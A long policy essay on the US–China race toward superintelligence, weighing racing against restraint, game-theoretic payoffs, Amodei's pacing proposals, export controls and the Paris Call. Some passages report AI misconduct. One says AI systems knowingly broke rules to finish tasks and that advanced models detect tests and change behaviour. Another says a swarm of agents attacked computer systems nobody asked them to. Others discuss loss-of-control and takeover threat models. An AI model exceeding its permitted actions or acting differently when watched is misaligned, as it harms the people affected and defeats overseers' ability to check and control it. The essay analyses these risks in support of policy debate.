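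In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories ranged from Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Unlike the 2023 sentence, the call offered governments a remedy, but it left open how they would enforce it.

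If the danger is shared, a government benefits when a rival learns to control its own AI systems. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington could share methods of controlling AI in the same way, even without a treaty. It would have to choose which methods to share carefully, because one that makes AI more obedient may also make it a better weapon.

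### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman try to refute the case for racing using its own assumptions. They accept that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival. They then argue that a racing state would have to get past three dangers.

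The first danger is war. A decisive advantage would have to include a way around nuclear deterrence. If China or Russia knew that the United States was about to acquire one, it might attack American data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Washington could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, but then they would not be racing to build it. It could try to keep the project secret, but it would have to hide huge data centres and their electricity use. Its rivals might also decide not to attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

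Spying makes the problem worse. Rivals can keep up if they can steal the American work, and they have more reason to attack if they can't.

The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but argue that it is both more likely and more serious if AI can give its makers a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would also be a terrible threat to its makers if it escaped their control. The advantage would probably have to come from a sudden jump in ability, since rivals could match or disrupt slow progress. Such a jump would leave little time to adapt control methods, and a race would draw people and money away from that work.

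Finally, success would concentrate power. The officials or company directors who controlled the system could overpower their opponents at home as well as abroad. A secret, hurried project would give courts, legislators and voters little chance to prevent this. Americans who want to race often say they are protecting democracy from Chinese dictatorship, but winning might end democracy in the United States.

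Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example to show why a state might still race. In it, American leaders believe they have a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if they build it. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, an outcome they consider as bad as losing control. They build it because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance.

This example counts only one of the three dangers. Suppose that war and concentrated power each add an independent 10% chance of disaster. The chance of avoiding all three is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so racing carries about a 27% chance of disaster and holding back is better. An agreement could also make holding back better, even if loss of control were the only danger, provided it reduced the chance of a Chinese project to less than 10%.

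The argument about concentrated power may be the least persuasive to decision-makers, because a president who expected to control superintelligence might not see such power as a disaster. The argument also works only on someone who expects superintelligence to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that in December 2024 most American politicians wanted a general lead in technology, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

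Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. States can control a weapon most easily if inspectors can tell it apart from civilian technology and if it is not part of everyday economic and military life. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because for now it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They concede that this may change if developers learn to spread the work across many sites or to use much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore protect states only temporarily.

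### What a lone racer risks

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion but give up more of the racers' assumptions. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power.
- People who control AGI could use it to dominate others.
- A state could start a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
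- A series of smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse.
- People could gradually hand over control to systems that each do what their users want.

Technical research on making AI follow its makers' intentions would directly address only the first. The others also require laws and agreements, and institutions need time to adjust. A race leaves less time for all of this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how their arguments change the game by adjusting its payoffs. The table compares their payoffs with Katzke and Futerman's. The numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters.

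| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, after counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, after also doubting that a lead would be decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third, but it still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 either way) and better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs give a stag hunt in which a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

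The games differ mainly in how well a state does by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the dangers of racing only when both states race, but a state that races alone could also lose control of AGI, misuse it or provoke an attack. If these risks lowered its payoff from 3 to 2, their game would become a stag hunt too.

They also argue that a state can provoke the race it fears, and that holding back makes its rival less likely to race. They do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no government is ever certain of that.

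Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, with a third author, so the two papers are not independent support for each other. The later paper covers war more fully. It argues that a race could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and tempt a weaker state to let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A race could also make a conflict over Taiwan more likely, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

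### The case for winning

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In September 2026 Trump said, while playing down calls for slower development, that the United States was leading "China, and all others" and would continue to.

The message that the leader wins has a serious argument behind it. If superintelligence gave one state lasting control over the others, a country that wrongly held back might never get a second chance. Holding back would not remove the danger of humans losing control of the system either, because a rival could still build it, and the cautious country would then face both that danger and the risk of foreign rule.

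Many people who make this argument also think a treaty would in practice restrain only the United States, because journalists, courts and employees could expose cheating by American companies, while the Chinese government could hide its own violations. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to stop its partners from enforcing them. NIPP expects agreements on technology to put the United States at a disproportionate disadvantage.

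China's record on trade is a good reason to demand inspections, but a weaker reason to reject every agreement. A government can break a trade deal through thousands of small subsidies and regulations. A superintelligence project that needed a few enormous data centres would be harder to hide. The government's motives might also differ, since cheating on trade is profitable, while breaking an agreement on superintelligence could endanger the country that did it.

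Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes a different case for speed in the Perry World House collection. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. They may assume the worst and act on it. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

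Faster development would shorten that period. Kreps also expects AGI to help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions, a blockade or a military move. If both sides ran similar simulations, they might misread each other less often.

Her argument does not support a secret race for dominance. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, and assumes enough openness for them to follow one another's progress through published tests and figures on computing power. She admits that a state could lose out by opening up if its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. A race would probably make secrecy more tempting. Her argument also matters less if full AGI arrives in a few years, rather than the 15 to 30 she assumed, because the uncertain period will then be short anyway.

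Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, replies in the same collection that speed is dangerous. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage admits that companies may also have become more efficient at testing, but notes that they still release models with faults they could easily have found.

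### What the race message achieves at home

A politician who says the United States must beat China gives voters and legislators a reason to accept spending, deregulation or secrecy that they might otherwise oppose. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

According to Transformer, the American fear of losing the AI race began in 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When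 the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in requests for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.

Military suppliers benefited as well. Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company, Scale AI, received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

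These examples show that the message was useful to the people who spread it, but not that it was false or that it changed the decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. The Pentagon had reasons to want AI regardless of what companies told it.

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the groups that seem to have shaped President Joe Biden's policy on China. Transformer discloses this, and its criticism of those groups suggests that the funding did not determine its conclusions.

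### How decisive would a lead be?

James Fearon, another political scientist in the Perry World House collection, doubts that even AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once without having tested the plan in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its computers from outside networks. If Fearon is right, the winner of the race could become much richer and stronger but still could not safely invade a nuclear power.

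The size of the lead matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To get that far ahead, a country would have to stop rivals from stealing its models. On a common five-point scale of security, people generally rate AI companies two or three, and only a five would keep out the most determined attacks by a powerful state.

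oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian foreign-policy institute, finds that open models regularly catch up with the leaders within months. Yet it also describes AI as "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Both can be true only if a lead of a few months is enough to win.

Whether the leader wins an AI race depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. If AI advances steadily, a country six months behind will stay roughly six months behind and can probably still defend itself. If AI systems begin designing much better successors within those six months, the gap could become enormous. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process may already be visible in the use of AI to write software. But Katzke and Futerman point out that the faster AI improves itself, the less time the leader has to check that it still controls the results.

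Doubts about a decisive lead also weaken part of the argument against racing. If AGI can't overcome nuclear deterrence, China has less reason to bomb American data centres. A speaker can't consistently tell a government both that AGI would bring little military advantage and that rivals would rationally go to war to stop it. There could still be a danger of war if leaders wrongly believed that AGI would be decisive.

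### How likely is loss of control?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from power-seeking AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Such a system might still fail to escape human control. They also quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it "hard to be extremely confident" that the danger was either large or absent.

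Evidence from real systems has grown since then. AI systems have knowingly broken rules to complete their tasks. The most advanced ones can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes tests less reassuring. The evidence shows that developers can't yet fully control what they build, but it doesn't show that a much more capable system would take over.

In the worked example at the start, a state with a cautious rival did better by holding back once the risk of racing alone passed 10%. A government that put the risk at 1% would race, and no existing evidence could prove it wrong. A race may also raise the risk if companies cut testing, as Brundage describes. The "nobody wins" message is therefore more convincing as a warning about hurried development than as a claim that AGI is certain to escape.

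### Is China racing to AGI?

Chinese policy has concentrated on using AI throughout the economy. The government's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. China's economic planning body compares AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet, which spread over decades and had no single winner.

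The companies are more ambitious, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu raised about $2 billion in several funding rounds and a share offering, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which they think will need a body to act in the physical world.

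Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that Americans have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and Transformer all rely partly on his research, and one of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese technology policy, also describes Beijing's approach as practical and focused on how AI can serve its goals within five years.

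A secret Chinese project is still possible, though Katzke and Futerman's reasons for thinking the United States could not hide one apply to China too. A bigger problem is that Beijing could later decide to race. China already has capable companies and engineers, so even if the American government saw no race today, it would still have to watch for one. That is a reason for good intelligence and for an agreement before either side commits to a race.

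The United States may not have been in an all-out race either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still moved between countries. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre rejected the term "arms race" because AI accounted for only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. That figure excludes private companies, which account for most spending on advanced AI. A race between companies could create many of the same dangers even if no government had decided to join it.

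### The Cambridge essays

The Bennett School of Public Policy published the Cambridge project's essays on the race story in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* in June 2026. The project's director, Verity Harding, accepts that countries will compete over AI but, like the critics in Lawfare, denies that there is a finish line. According to Computer Weekly, she argues that leaders who believe in an unknown finish line have only one rule, which is never to slow down or help anyone else speed up.

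The claim that an AI race has no finish line is easier to defend for AI in general than for superintelligence. No country "won" electricity, but a system that quickly improved itself might produce a winner or a catastrophe. Harding's argument is therefore stronger against politicians who want American technology to dominate world markets than against the commission that called for a race to AGI.

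She recommends the space race as a model because it led to rules that both superpowers accepted. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, while each was still trying to put a person on the Moon first. This suggests that rivals can agree on limits while they compete. But the treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither country needed to reach the Moon, whereas an agreement to stop short of superintelligence would ban what the rivals are racing to build.

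The historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressure can keep states in such competitions as much as real need can, as it did during the missile gap. The economist Diane Coyle thinks the race metaphor harms countries outside the contest by making AI policy seem like a choice between Washington and Beijing. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns that these countries can also lose influence by being complacent about new technology. A government can therefore reject the race story and still have good reasons to invest in AI.

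### What governments did after each message

The Bletchley summit took place five months after the extinction statement, and the signatories' fame probably helped put the danger on its agenda. But the British government might well have held a summit without the statement, since ChatGPT had amazed the public in late 2022 and the government wanted to lead in AI regulation.

The United States was competing with China even as it signed the Bletchley declaration. Two weeks before the summit, the Biden administration had tightened its limits on sales of advanced chips to China. In February 2025, the new Trump administration refused to sign a milder declaration at a summit in Paris, although China signed it. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The evidence of danger had not weakened since Bletchley, so the change of government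 explains the refusal better than the wording of either declaration does.

The race message is no better at predicting policy. Biden's officials cited the need to stay ahead of China when they restricted chip sales, and Trump's officials cited it when they relaxed some of those restrictions, arguing that America wins if the rest of the world depends on its technology. Transformer reports that several of Trump's officials do not expect AGI soon. The two administrations drew nearly opposite conclusions from similar words because they had different beliefs about the prize.

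The slogan may still have affected which options both governments ignored. If everyone in Washington assumes the aim is to win, officials may spend little time on proposals for mutual restraint. This is hard to prove, because historians would have to explain why something did not happen. The slogan did not rule out diplomacy, however, since Trump used it in the same year he made agreements on AI with President Xi Jinping.

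By June 2026 neither message had produced much restraint. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. He thought only money and physical limits were holding them back, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) begins with a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building AI that is safe and widely available. The signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and they name loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among those risks.

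The signatories promise to develop common methods of testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive results and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to build ways to shut down their models, including during training. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. These measures could make a later agreement easier, because states would be using similar tests and hearing about the same failures.

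But nobody promised to slow down or stop at a particular level of ability. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the text sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak to be effective. Outside evaluation of models applies only "where appropriate".

Accounts of who signed differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

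US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, so the US government had heard the message before it declined to sign. It may have objected more to the promises about regulation and legal responsibility than to the description of the danger. China's reasons are even less clear, since it had signed the vaguer Bletchley Declaration.

Less than a week later, the United States joined eight partners in a different AI agreement, which aims to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks that face risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The Paris Call would have committed the United States to oversight of its own AI companies, while this accord was meant to protect them. Because of that difference, the two decisions alone don't show that the United States signs agreements about a rival and refuses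 agreements about a common danger.

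## Proposals to lead in AI in order to make it safe

The most developed version of the hybrid framing treats a lead in AI as a safety margin. Its supporters accept both that AGI could escape its makers' control and that a hostile state with AGI could dominate other states. They want the United States to get far enough ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. With a lead of a year rather than a month, it could spend some of that time testing its systems.

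### Three earlier plans

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and wanted the US government to build it before China in something like a new Manhattan Project. He thought a lead of one or two years would give the United States some time to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months would force it to hurry through the most dangerous stage. He was therefore alarmed by poor security at American AI companies, which might let China steal the key discoveries.

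Aschenbrenner also proposed a way to end the race. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026) says that the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission adopted similar logic a few months later when it called for a race to AGI. The timing is consistent with Aschenbrenner's influence, but the commission had been studying competition with China for more than twenty years and may have reached the idea without him.

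In October 2024 Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. The coalition would build powerful AI quickly, and the essay did not ask companies to slow down. The coalition would also keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

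*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) relies on threatening rivals as well as staying ahead of them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who had told Trump in January that America must win the AI war. They opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because, like Katzke and Futerman, they thought China might attack it. They argued that any state trying to gain dominance through AI should expect sabotage, starting with spying and cyberattacks and perhaps ending with missiles. They called this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The United States would still compete in chips and military AI, and both it and China would try to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

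The three plans differ on what China would do as it fell behind. Aschenbrenner and Amodei expected China to accept a deal eventually, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected it to attack the leading project if it saw no other way to stop the project.

### The essay of September 2026

By 2026 Amodei wanted a slowdown too, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. First, AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and this process might outrun people's ability to control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

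He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this whatever others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because competition law might otherwise hinder such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

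*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei's rule that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Those projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid and, if they kept control, could "militarily dominate democracies".

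Amodei therefore asked Washington to protect the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted it to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and China's remote use of foreign data centres. He also wanted better security at AI companies and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). Amodei believed these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. But he also wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation.

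The plan depends on the restrictions to lengthen the United States' lead, because a lead of several months is too short to allow an extra year or two. But the restrictions would take years to have their full effect, and Amodei expected serious danger within 6 to 12 months. During the first year, the United States would have to manage with the lead it already had or reach an agreement with China sooner.

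### What changed in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is mainly about American law. Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. He also proposed a "speed limit" that would make a company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. In the meantime, Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

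In September, Amodei suggested slowing the industry down by either limiting the computing power that companies use for research or blocking models that became too capable for their safeguards. The newsletter *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he now prefers blocking models, because it would reward companies for making them safer.

Amodei's position on China had changed less. He still wanted Washington to seek cooperation while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed a hotline for AI incidents that the White House and Beijing had agreed on since his first essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei now backed three bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, and argued that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He still rejected a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian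 states must not build powerful AI first.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) notes that Amodei's second essay rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small. If so, the plan had come to depend more on the American lead and less on China's agreement.

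### What a 12-month lead could buy

The argument depends on four claims: the United States has a lead, it can keep that lead, it will use it to work on safety, and China will later bargain instead of rushing to catch up.

Suppose that at full speed the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 36. Each project has an independent 20% chance of losing control of its system, and six extra months of safety work would cut that chance to 10%. If neither country slows down, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%.

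| What happens | US reaches AGI in month | China reaches AGI in month | Chance that at least one loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 24 | 36 | 36% |
| US slows down by six months | 30 | 36 | 28% |
| US slows down and shares its safety methods | 30 | 36 | 19% |
| US slows down and China rushes | 30 | 28 | 37% |
| Both slow down by six months | 30 | 42 | 19% |

If the United States slows down by six months, it still finishes six months ahead. The overall danger falls only to 28%, because China's project is as risky as before. The United States could use its remaining lead to share its safety methods with China, which would reduce the danger to 19% if the methods worked equally well there.

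If China instead reacts to the restrictions by pooling its computing power and skipping tests, it finishes first, in month 28, with a 30% chance of losing control. The overall danger is then 37%, slightly worse than if nobody had slowed down. If the United States expects this, it might cut its slowdown to four months to finish at the same time as China. Assuming that each month of safety work helps equally, its own risk would then be about 13% and the overall danger about 39%.

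American companies may also not use the lead to slow down. If chip controls delay China by another six months but American companies continue at full speed, the United States will be 18 months ahead and the danger will still be 36%.

The example assumes that the United States does not use its AGI to stop the Chinese project. Stopping it could remove the risk from China's system, but the prospect of being stopped would give China a strong reason to hurry or attack first.

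### Does the lead exist, and can it last?

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind America's. Lifland agrees that the United States is ahead but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than its lead.

Measuring a country's lead in AI with a single number can also be misleading. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that one country might have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories or better robots. A few months' lead on a general test matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. But the gap between the best models is the right measure for deciding how long to delay a dangerous model, because it shows roughly when the rival could build the same thing.

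*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who think a slowdown would let China win misjudge what China can do. The missile gap comparison is a useful warning against inflated estimates. But Chinese companies can learn a good deal from American models' answers, and the Soviet Union had no similar way to close the real missile gap.

The American lead in chips is longer. According to Finviz, Amodei has said that the United States is "years ahead" in chips and that cutting China off would provide "the time and the buffer" to deal with AI's dangers. Some evidence suggests that the controls work. Brookings finds that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, partly because of American restrictions and partly because they have less money.

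Still, being years ahead in chips has produced a lead of only months in models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself warned in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Anthropic competes with those companies and was asking for tighter controls, so it had reasons to stress the threat. But if its warning was right, almost four years of chip controls had not secured the lead.

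The controls also depend on politics. In January 2026 the Trump administration was easing its limits so that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. Amodei called such sales "crazy" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). If a plan needs strict controls for three to five years, they have to last through at least one change of president.

### Would anyone spend it?

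Amodei's rule sets a maximum for the slowdown but no minimum, so a company that slowed down by a day would obey it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, wanted the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A government that took this literally would never slow down, because every month spent on safety makes the lead smaller.

The national lead is also shared among companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI are a few weeks apart, neither can slow down for six months without falling behind the other, even if both are a year ahead of China. They would have to slow down together, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need the government's support. Trump rejected the call for a slowdown within days of the September essay.

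The companies responded more warmly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal. But Karpf doubts that the industry can police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Amodei has raised a similar concern. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

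By December some companies had given up a little time. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, according to Parekh. Lifland's group estimated how much delay Anthropic's measures and proposals would produce, using its own forecasting model:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, as proposed in law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
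| Waiting period of 14 days, if adopted throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. The figures for the proposed law rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Lifland expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research can continue while the training run waits, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this effect.

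On these figures, the proposed law could fit within a lead of several months, but it would provide much less time than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that safety rules under discussion would reduce the American lead only slightly. That is a good answer to people who think any regulation would hand victory to China. Such rules would also leave most of the lead unused.

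### Would China bargain?

Supporters of pressure can point to the INF Treaty, but NATO had offered to give up its own new missiles as part of the deal. In Amodei's plan, the United States would keep its chip controls and its lead while asking China to cooperate.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They still want Washington to threaten to restrict trade, but in order to get a mutual agreement. In the example above, if both countries agreed to slow down for six months, AGI would be much safer, but China would still reach it a year after the United States.

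A lead can make restraint easier for the leader and harder for the rival. In the earlier stag hunt, with risks of 20% and 25%, inspections let a state partly catch up with a cheating rival, which reduced how much it had to trust that rival before holding back. A lead could do the same for the United States. But if mutual restraint leaves China in second place, and China values that at −5 instead of 0, it needs to see a 50% chance of American restraint before it will hold back. If it values second place at −10 or worse, it won't hold back however much it trusts the United States.

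The leader could reduce that downside by sharing the benefits of AI, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed in 2024. But China would have to believe that a much stronger United States would keep its promise. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan or the American AI industry while it still could. *Superintelligence Strategy* had based its deterrent on a similar fear.

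Chinese companies may be no more willing than the government to accept permanent American leadership. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu felt forced to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One researcher's opinion is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but Liu feared that a few companies would control AI, and he was not reassured by the promise that the most safety-minded American company would lead.

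### Too hostile or too cautious?

Shultz welcomed Amodei's outside evaluators and efforts to get rival companies talking, but accused him of stoking an AI cold war with China, the country whose cooperation mattered most. China's commerce ministry reacted similarly, calling Amodei's essay proof that Washington wanted technological hegemony. Shultz also objected that Amodei had implied, without evidence, that Chinese developers did not care about losing control of AI.

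Mowshowitz takes a position between Amodei and Shultz. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, about Amodei's January essay, he supports export controls but doubts that aggressively adversarial language leads to good results. Amodei could have described the controls as temporary and said what China would have to do to get them lifted. Calmer language might help Chinese officials who wanted to cooperate, but it would solve only part of the problem because they would still see the United States withholding chips.

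Bauschard argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese government. This is not quite fair, since Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and could dominate democracies if they kept control. A stronger objection is that if China lost control of an AI system, a lead might give Americans better defences but would not protect them if the system could defeat those defences.

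Other critics thought Amodei too cautious. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump against the plan. A slowdown gives a rival time to catch up, and a government that overestimates its lead may lose it. If American officials think China is four to 12 months behind, Amodei's rule should allow them to slow down by only four months. But Leavy's objection is only about the danger of losing the race. If a rushed American project has a 20% chance of losing control of its system, then one time in five the United States would gain little by finishing first.

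Amodei's defenders can reply that restraint without a lead would be unsafe too. A country that is level with its rival might lose the contest by pausing for a month, and would have little to bargain with if talks failed. This is a good reason to keep some lead while negotiating, but a weaker reason to seek the largest lead possible, because a lead that large may leave China with nothing to gain from an agreement.

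Lifland would reverse the order, with the United States pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it was serious, then trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. A pause would be a credible signal, because a government that only wanted to win would be reluctant to give up months of its lead. With a lead of several months, though, the United States could not pause for long before deciding whether China's response was good enough.

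Verification would help with that decision. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for a coordinated international slowdown of automated AI research. A later report from IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American and Chinese officials use their talks on AI to prepare ways to check compliance. Inspectors could begin that work before either government agrees to slow down, and it would not require China to accept second place.

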